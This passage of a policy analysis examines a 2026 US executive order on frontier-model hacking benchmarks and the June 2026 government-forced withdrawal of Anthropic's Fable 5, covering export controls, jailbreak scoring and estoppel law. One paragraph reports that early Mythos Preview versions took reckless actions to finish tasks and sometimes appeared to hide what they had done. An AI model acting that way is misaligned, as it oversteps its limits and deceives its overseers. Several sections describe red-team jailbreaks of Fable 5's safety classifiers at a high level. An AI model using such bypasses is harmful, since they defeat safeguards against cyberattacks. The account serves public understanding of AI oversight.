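A developer also cannot check in advance whether its model will qualify, because the benchmark is secret, so it has to ask. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that participating developers would have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and there is no defined standard. As written, though, section 3 imposes no burden on a designated developer, since designation only makes the voluntary options in clause (b) available.

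Sources disagree on how voluntary the benchmark itself is. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes it as something "against which industry may assess their models". Breaking Defense (2026), a trade publication, wrote that companies could not opt out of this part. Both are partly right. A developer can keep an unreleased model away from the NSA by not sharing it, but clause (a) doesn't stop the agency from testing a model it has obtained as a customer, as it had with Mythos Preview.

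Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. Under (b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.

Under (b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which mainly protect the developer's secrets. The Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) instead described the period as running up to public release, as did many others. The difference matters for Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order. Anthropic announced its release to partners on 7 April, so under this clause the government could have had the model from 8 March. A period counted back from public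 release would have had no start date, because Anthropic planned no public release of the model.

Even the correct date is fairly late, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, 12 days before the government's 30 days would have begun.

The clause's "up to" 30 days is a ceiling, so a developer that gave three days' access would still be within the framework. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order does not define "other trusted partners". The order also sets no minimum time between release to partners and release to the public. A developer could leave three months for repairs or launch the next day, and one that had no partner stage would have no date from which to count the 30 days. Without a minimum, the cut from 90 days is also hard to measure.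 If the draft counted back from public release, as most accounts suggest, the government might get a model less than 60 days later than it would have under the draft.

Under (b)(iii), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is valuable because it lets a bank find flaws in its own systems before criminals do, an advantage over banks that have to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledged that joint selection gives officials a way to pick winners and losers.

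Clause (c), which bars mandatory licensing, applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves the authority other laws give government departments, so the Commerce Department kept its export powers, which it used against Anthropic later that month.

Section 3 does not specify what happens when a test goes badly. It does not require the government to warn the developer by a certain date, or the developer to respond. The framework that agencies wrote under the order may have filled these gaps, but they did not publish it.

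### What a cyber benchmark leaves out

A model becomes "covered" only through its hacking ability. If it was mediocre at hacking, section 3 would not apply to it, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or was unusually good at manipulating people. The White House meant the scope to be narrow. *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, published on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes the president's science office as denying that it was conducting "oversight of all new models".

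Starting with a narrow focus on hacking is defensible. Mythos had made the risk urgent, and hacking is easier to measure than most dangers because an attack on a test network either works or doesn't. CAISI could still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. But a benchmark of capability doesn't measure safeguards, so two models with the same score would be equally "covered" even if one refused nearly every criminal request and the other refused none.

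Misalignment is the more awkward omission, because Mythos Preview had itself raised concerns about it. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people follow the skilled guide up harder climbs. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done.

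Anthropic had run a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The think tank concluded that tests before deployment remain necessary but cannot be the main means of control, and that control should rely more on staged releases and live monitoring. NSA tests of the model's hacking ability would have been of little use for this problem, however much time the agency had.

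The civilian testers at CAISI, who covered the other risks, also became less visible. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, added that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally. On 26 June Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible. He pointed out that its reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Much of what the NSA learns about hacking has to stay secret, but that is hardly true of everything CAISI does.

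### Ninety days, thirty or none

The main argument for a longer window is that it gives people more time to make and install repairs. A model like Mythos Preview can find flaws faster than people can fix them, and a repair only helps once hospitals and local utilities have installed it. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that 90 days would significantly burden developers, but that the threat justified it. They also argued that companies might be slower to adopt new models whose risks nobody had checked. Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to go much further. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

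An obvious objection is that a developer that takes part releases its models later than one that doesn't. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which gives a rough idea of how much the delay matters. At that rate, it grows by about 55% in 90 days and about 16% in 30. AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast, and hacking is only one skill, but a model held back for three months could lose much of its lead.

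Fast progress also limits the benefit of waiting. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Holding one model back gives defenders little extra time if a rival releases a similar one a few weeks later. A waiting period would work better if all the leading developers observed it, but a voluntary framework cannot ensure that.

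Another argument for a short window is that the government would have fewer models to test at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed to a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. At that pace, the government would be testing about six models at once if each review took 90 days, compared with about two if each took 30. But a shorter window does not reduce the work per model, so the testers would have to either work faster or find out less.

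Sacks opposed even a voluntary review. He expected Chinese models to have advanced hacking skills within six months, whatever American companies did, and wanted the government to strengthen the country's computer systems instead of constraining its developers. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek lends his timing some support. He also worried that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final order's review periods and trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Sacks nevertheless defended that order in public, citing its ban on licensing.

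Frazier and Rozenshtein replied that without an order the government would still get involved, but by phone call and on terms that changed from case to case. For example, the government opposed the wider release of Mythos Preview weeks before Trump signed the order. Their argument for written rules is persuasive, but it is less clear that section 3 supplied them, since the threshold was secret and agencies still had to settle the most important terms. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

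## June 2026: Fable 5 is withdrawn after government testing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Testers from at least one government had tried to break its safeguards before the release. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users until 1 July.

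### One model, two sets of safeguards

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch post, announced that they now were. The company released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 runs on the same weights without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, starting with the Project Glasswing partners that already used Mythos Preview.

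The most important of the extra safeguards are classifiers that intercept risky requests. For hacking, a small program called a probe checks the model's internal activity in all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead in most of Anthropic's products, and the user gets a notice. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests too, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

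A user who completely bypassed Fable 5's classifiers would have had something close to Mythos 5, which was much better at hacking than Opus 4.8. In a test that asked for working attacks on an outdated version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88%), compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no separate hacking scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers consistently triggered on such tests and Opus 4.8 took over. In another exploitation test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, though only after 27 turns on average.

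### What officials had seen before 9 June

Britain's AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found them about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The model took over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in six of ten attempts, but did not fully take over a similar network with some basic defences.

AISI also attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, they extended it so that it sometimes worked for several steps of a hacking task, though they could not reliably get the model through a complete long task. They were still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

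Anthropic published these findings in its system card, with AISI's warning that they were interim results from a "compressed testing window". In the launch post, Anthropic also mentioned AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak. On the same day Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote publicly that the team had made "substantial progress" towards one, according to Wheatley (2026) in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. AISI's published findings contain no request to delay the release.

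Private testers had less success. In a public prize contest, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a specific task. But the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's, and they could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface. A smaller private contest on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". AISI found that they lasted roughly that long for complete hacking tasks, but only hours for single questions.

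Much less is public about the American tests. The claim that they took place comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on 12 June after receiving the directive. The statement lists the US government among those who red-teamed Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, for "thousands of hours in total". It does not name the agency, give the government's share of those hours or report what officials concluded. CAISI is the obvious candidate because it had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but the system card's chapter on hacking names no American government tester. The chapter mentions one unnamed outside partner, which could have been an American agency or a private firm.

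Officials seem to have known the release was coming. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to several people, the government had made clear to Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the executive order. But agencies had until 1 August to write the order's framework. Anthropic gave the model to its partners and the public on the same day, so a full 30 days of government access would have had to begin on 10 May, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order.

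AISI's testing of Fable 5 is therefore well established, while the evidence that the US government tested it before launch is Anthropic's own statement. It is less clear whether American officials objected before the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said that until 12 June the government had given no sign that it considered exporting Fable a security threat. An administration official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to "pause releasing the latest models". The official could have meant a request before the launch or the calls on 12 June.

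Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that, before the launch, the NSA was already pressing the administration to impose emergency export controls. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. None of this shows that anyone told Anthropic about the NSA's concerns over the coming release.

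Anthropic did not make the stronger claim of government approval for Fable 5 in either its launch post or its 12 June statement. The approval that Herrera and Nolan describe covered a list of customers for an earlier model.

### From Amazon's report to the directive

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 after its launch and found a way past the safeguards that gave them information usable in a cyberattack. They promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking skills of every company's frontier models.

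On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had a series of tense calls with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. From then on, the company needed a licence to make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. According to Anthropic, he gave no specific details of the security concern.

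Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The first failure came at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Read literally, the directive also covered AISI's British staff, who were still testing Fable's safeguards at launch. Anthropic's statement mentions no exemption for them.

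### Two accounts of 12 June

Officials say Anthropic left them no choice but to impose the controls. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed Politico's account that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". David Sacks wrote that the White House had asked Amodei to patch Fable 5 or take it down, and that Amodei had declined. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. In this version, Anthropic brushed off the first warnings and claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Officials at the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt the company could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously.

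Anthropic's side disputes most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that there had been no retreat and that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said that officials gave no details in the first call and asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Anthropic wrote in its statement that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to review code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It called the directive a misunderstanding and argued that no developer could release a new model if the government recalled every model over a finding like this.

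The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Officials complain mainly that Anthropic would not withdraw the model, while Anthropic denies refusing to fix it. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was probably the only way to comply that afternoon. Fortune (2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. The deadline and the hours of calls could both have happened on the same Friday. The accounts are harder to reconcile on how much officials told Anthropic about the problem before they demanded action, and most of the evidence on that comes from unnamed people on each side.

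Officials also gave different reasons for the controls. On Friday, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Over the weekend, Sacks wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved" and that Anthropic had to act next. A better classifier would have met Sacks's demand but would not have strengthened the government's systems.

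### How much the bypass unlocked

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over the next two weeks and published its conclusions in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had not mentioned this code on 12 June.

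Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not already get. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* likewise judged that the capabilities described were not cutting-edge.

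It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a task that Haiku can do cannot show how much the jailbreak can unlock. To find out, a tester would have to try the same technique on tasks that only Mythos-class models can do. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no skills unique to those models, but did not describe such a test. Fox Business, however, reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. It did not name the five companies or describe their evidence.

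Anthropic said the technique bypassed only a "safety margin" in its classifiers, which it sets to block many probably harmless requests as well as harmful and ambiguous ones. If a jailbreak gets one of the probably harmless requests through, the classifier has failed, but the attacker has gained very little. Anthropic placed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far in this minor category.

That description fits Amazon's finding better than AISI's. AISI wrote that its jailbreak sometimes allowed several steps of "malicious" activity, and that it was trying to extend the technique to whole tasks. This account was public on launch day, and early coverage linked the directive to it. Yet officials acted after hearing from Amazon, whose finding looks narrower, at least as Anthropic describes it. They may have had unpublished evidence about Amazon's technique, or a personal warning from the head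 of a major company may have influenced them more than a passage in a long system card.

### Reactions, and the return of Mythos 5

On 14 June more than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, sided with Anthropic in an open letter. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process". According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), the signatories considered the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them regularly used other models for security work. They thought it was dangerous to take away good defensive tools without good reason while Chinese models were only months behind.

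Their argument goes further than Anthropic's. If Mythos is not uniquely good at hacking, even a complete jailbreak of Fable would matter less, but Anthropic would also have less reason to keep Mythos from the public. Anthropic still maintained that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model.

Other critics objected to the procedure. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported the complaint that the controls amounted to licensing, which the executive order had explicitly ruled out ten days earlier. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in the George W. Bush administration, later called the approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the same bureau was letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China.

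By 14 June senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington, but two days later the talks had stalled. Journalists reported that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can currently provide such safeguards, as Anthropic had written when it launched the model and many security experts told Herrera and Nolan.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though only Fable 5 had cyber safeguards. This was probably because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

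OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of vetted customers. The government had asked it to limit the release, and OpenAI delayed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

This disrupted OpenAI's customers much less than losing a model they had already started using would have. OpenAI also received a clear objection before the public launch, which Anthropic says it never did. But the request came before the agencies had finished the executive order's benchmark. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a developer that did not satisfy the administration, so its agreement is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

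### The settlement of 30 June

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic wrote that in the remaining cases the model might give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The percentage doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new technique.

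Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Security professionals had already complained that Fable blocked ordinary defensive work. Searching code for flaws is a large part of that work, so it is hard to block Amazon's technique without hindering defenders. In July Anthropic gave its next model, Claude Opus 5, the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it loosened the restrictions on source-code vulnerability work. This was less risky because Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws.

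CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Its researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. Anthropic did not say how long the tests took or whether CAISI had tested the old safeguards before the launch. If it had, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers had already examined. Either way, the results suggest that the withdrawn version was well protected, which makes the directive harder to justify as an emergency. The directive could still have been right, because strong safeguards can have a gap worth closing.

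Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. This public approval came three weeks after the model's release.

The directive had restricted foreigners' access, but the published terms barely mention nationality. Axios noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the Commerce Department's concerns about foreign access. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 when everyone else did. Commerce seems to have used a law about who may receive a technology to get Anthropic to change how its model behaves.

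### A scale for jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria and began drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
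| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and online |

Under such a scale, the government and Anthropic could agree on every score for Amazon's finding and still disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious. On Anthropic's account, the finding would score low on capability gain and probably on breadth. But it essentially consisted of a request to review code, so it might score high on ease of use and fairly high on discoverability. Anthropic's June proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores. A simple average would put the finding in the middle, but if a low capability gain limited the total, the finding would come out near the bottom.

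The first criterion also depends on what other models can do. As rival models improve, the same jailbreak adds less to what attackers already have, so its score falls even if the damage it could do stays the same. Scoring jailbreaks this way is reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw one product, but it does not address Jassy's wider concern that all the leading models might be dangerous.

Anthropic published a fuller draft in early July and invited criticism. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported that the company had also explained how it decides whether to allow, monitor or block a request. Anthropic set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and planned a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed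 their severity. The June proposal did not set a score at which a government should act.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made four commitments on 30 June, building partly on its existing work with the government:

- **Access before release.** For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, designated agencies get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. They can test both before broad release, with Anthropic staff assigned to help.
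- **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share its new safeguards for testing. It will also share its threat reports before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse created by the executive order.
- **Resources for joint research.** The company will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government tests and research.
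- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first commitment covers safeguards as well as capabilities, so it is broader than the executive order's hacking benchmark. But Anthropic did not specify how many days the testers would get or promise to wait for their conclusions. The government did not publicly commit to raising its objections before a launch. Even if both sides had followed these terms in early June, Amazon could still have found its jailbreak after the release, and the terms did not specify what should happen in that case.

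Lutnick described the deal differently in a letter seen by Reuters, writing that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Sobhan, Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. Under the second condition, Anthropic could lose the right to offer the model to foreigners even if it met all its commitments.

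## Can a developer rely on the absence of an objection?

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Anthropic told the government several times it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that the government did not object. This account may be incomplete, because the source was close to the company and an official told Fox Business that the government had set expectations before the rollout. If it is right, this was a case of *non-objection*, in which a government body had tested a model and had not asked the developer to delay, change or withhold it.

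Whether Anthropic could reasonably expect to keep selling the model depends on whether "reasonably expect" refers to a prediction, a claim of fairness or a legal right. One can easily be justified without the others. For example, a tenant whose landlord has ignored her cat for five years can predict that he will keep ignoring it, and she can fairly complain if he gives her one day to get rid of it. But she may still lose in court if the lease forbids cats.

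### What Anthropic could have predicted

Past practice suggested that a recall was unlikely. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and no known recall had followed any of them. If those had been 40 launches like Fable's, the rule of three would put the chance of a recall below about 7.5%, with 95% confidence.

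They were not much like Fable's, though. Some covered unreleased models, and few can have involved a model as good at hacking. Anthropic also had its own reasons to worry, because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk and the White House had opposed wider access to Mythos Preview. On 2 June the company announced 150 new organisations for Project Glasswing, which set it up for a conflict with the administration, according to a Washington Post story relayed in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. A careful forecaster at Anthropic would have put the risk of some intervention well above 7.5%, even if nobody could have guessed its form.

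Silence from testers should lower a developer's estimate of the chance of a later restriction, but how much depends on whether problems are usually found before or after launch. As an invented example, suppose a developer puts the chance at 20% and thinks half of all restrictions would come with a warning before launch. If no warning comes, the chance falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%. If most restrictions follow discoveries made after launch, and only one in ten comes with a warning, the chance falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%. Jailbreaks tend to fit the second case, because far more people attack a model once it is public.

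The prediction changed for everyone after 12 June. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* interpreted the episode as setting a precedent that developers need permission to release a frontier model. A developer with such a model would now be unwise to treat silence as a good sign, and should try to get an explicit answer.

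### The case for reliance

Officials could have objected with much less disruption before the launch than after it. They had the model, according to Anthropic, and they knew the launch date. They could also have known about AISI's unfinished jailbreak, which Anthropic disclosed at launch. An official who thought that any bypass made Fable 5 too dangerous could have said so on 8 June, when an objection would have delayed the launch.

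By 12 June, an objection to Fable 5 meant recalling a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which builds tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint, which called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". A plaintiff seeking an urgent court order has good reason to use such strong language, but a small company that has built its product on one model can't wait long for it to come back.

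Some of the damage remained after the controls were lifted. An article in Lawfare described a loss of trust among users worldwide that would be difficult to repair, and noted that the Japanese laboratory Sakana was advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Fortune, however, judged that lifting the controls had returned the market to where it stood before the government intervened.

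There is a decent argument that a government that could easily have objected earlier, but didn't, should bear some of the consequences of objecting late. Legion has a stronger case for this than Anthropic, because Anthropic knew that AISI was still working on its jailbreak and chose to launch anyway, while Legion had no part in the tests or the release.

### The case against reliance

The testers had never offered to clear models for release. The 2024 joint reports disclaimed any judgement on whether a model was fit for release, and AISI's findings on Fable 5 were interim results from a short test. A developer that launches while a tester is still making progress has little basis for saying that the tester was satisfied.

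The bodies that tested Fable 5 also had no power to stop it. BIS, which had that power, left assessment to CAISI. This point is stronger in law than in fairness, because Anthropic had to deal with a single government, and CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the letter. It seems unreasonable for one department to test a product, raise no objection, and then explain that the office that stayed silent had no power to stop it.

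New facts are a better reason not to treat the government's earlier silence as binding. The public can keep testing a model long after the weeks available to pre-release testers. Amazon's researchers found their bypass after the launch, and if silence had been binding, officials would have had to ignore it, however serious it was.

If silence bound the government, cautious officials would also object to every model or refuse to test models at all. The US Supreme Court made a similar argument about official advice in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). If the government had to pay for its employees' mistakes, it might "cut back and impose strict controls" on information it now gives the public freely. The risk of refusal would be especially high at AISI, because nothing obliges it to test anyone's model.

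These arguments refute the claim that a model should stay on sale because officials didn't object to it, but not the more modest claim that officials should disclose the objections they already have, and should give reasons and a workable amount of time when they raise new ones.

How badly the government treated Anthropic by that standard depends on what information it acted on. If Amazon's report was serious and new, officials had nothing to disclose before 9 June. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. If she is right, officials could have learned as much from their own tests. And if the NSA was already pressing for export controls before the launch, as the Washington Post reported, someone in the government had an objection and kept it from the company. That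 would be the strongest ground for complaint, but the evidence for it comes from the Post's unnamed sources.

Officials point to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That may justify the government's firmness on 12 June, but it doesn't explain why the letter gave no reasons.

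### Estoppel against the United States

*Estoppel* is the legal rule that stops people from going back on conduct that someone else has reasonably relied on. Courts routinely apply it between private parties but almost never against the federal government. The Department of Justice's *209. Estoppel*, an archived page from its manual for government lawyers, notes that no Supreme Court decision has applied estoppel against the government.

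The closest precedent for silent or informal approval is *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984, opinion on FindLaw). A non-profit home nursing provider wanted to know whether Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, would cover wages that another federal grant already paid. It asked Travelers, the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments. The Medicare manager at Travelers said yes and confirmed it orally several times. The provider's annual budget grew from about $200,000 to about $900,000. Then the government decided the advice was wrong and demanded $71,480 back.

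The Court ruled against the provider for three reasons that bear directly on model testing. First, the provider lost only money that it should never have had. Second, it knew that Travelers passed questions on to the government and could not decide policy. Third, the advice was oral, which the Court thought mattered because putting an answer in writing makes an official reflect and lets others check it.

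Anthropic has a better case on loss than the nursing provider. Before 12 June it needed no known licence to offer Fable 5 to foreigners, so the directive took away a business it had been free to run. But a court would compare Anthropic's position with the one it would have been in if officials had objected in time. Anthropic would have earned nothing from Fable 5 for those weeks in that case either, so the silence caused only the extra harm of stopping after launch.

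Anthropic's case is weaker in every other respect. It received no answer, whereas the nursing provider did. CAISI resembles Travelers because it could test the model but could not decide whether the country would restrict it, and Anthropic knew that. In *INS v. Miranda* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an immigration agency's failure to deal with an application for 18 months fell far short of the misconduct that might support estoppel, so three weeks of silence from a testing centre will not support it either.

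*Richmond* also involved advice from the wrong agency. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, drove a school bus while drawing a disability pension. He asked Navy staff how much he could earn, and they gave him a rule that Congress had repealed. He earned too much and lost $3,993 in benefits. The board that first heard his case noted that the Navy did not run the pension scheme, and that the agency in charge would presumably have told him the correct rule.

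The Supreme Court ruled against him on a narrower ground, that only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. An export restriction involves no such payment, so *Richmond* doesn't settle Anthropic's case. The Court again declined to say that estoppel against the government could never succeed, but it noted that it had reversed every finding of such estoppel it had reviewed.

### Fair notice and reliance interests

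Other American doctrines protect people when officials suddenly change position, without treating the earlier position as a promise. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated an isolated swear word on television, but it tightened its policy in 2004 and applied the new policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had broadcast before the change. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside its decisions against the broadcasters because they had not been given fair notice of what the commission would forbid.

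Anthropic had no notice either, and even the order's own threshold was to be secret. Fair notice protects people against punishment for what they have already done, but it doesn't give them a right to continue. If Commerce had fined Anthropic for serving foreign users between 9 and 12 June, *Fox* would have been a strong defence. But Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement from 12 June onwards, and threatened penalties only for breaking it.

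*DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) looks more promising at first. It concerned DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people brought to the United States as children live and work there. The Supreme Court held that the Trump administration's decision to end the programme was unlawful, partly because the Department of Homeland Security had not considered how people had relied on it in choosing degrees, jobs and homes. The department had to weigh those interests, but it could still have decided that other concerns mattered more.

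The document that created DACA stated that it conferred no substantive right. The Court held that this disclaimer might weaken the reliance interests but did not excuse the department from considering them. The government would surely rely on a similar disclaimer in section 5(c) of Order 14409, which states that the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone could enforce against the United States. But under the reasoning in *Regents*, Commerce would still have had to consider Legion and its Canadian developers before cutting off their model.

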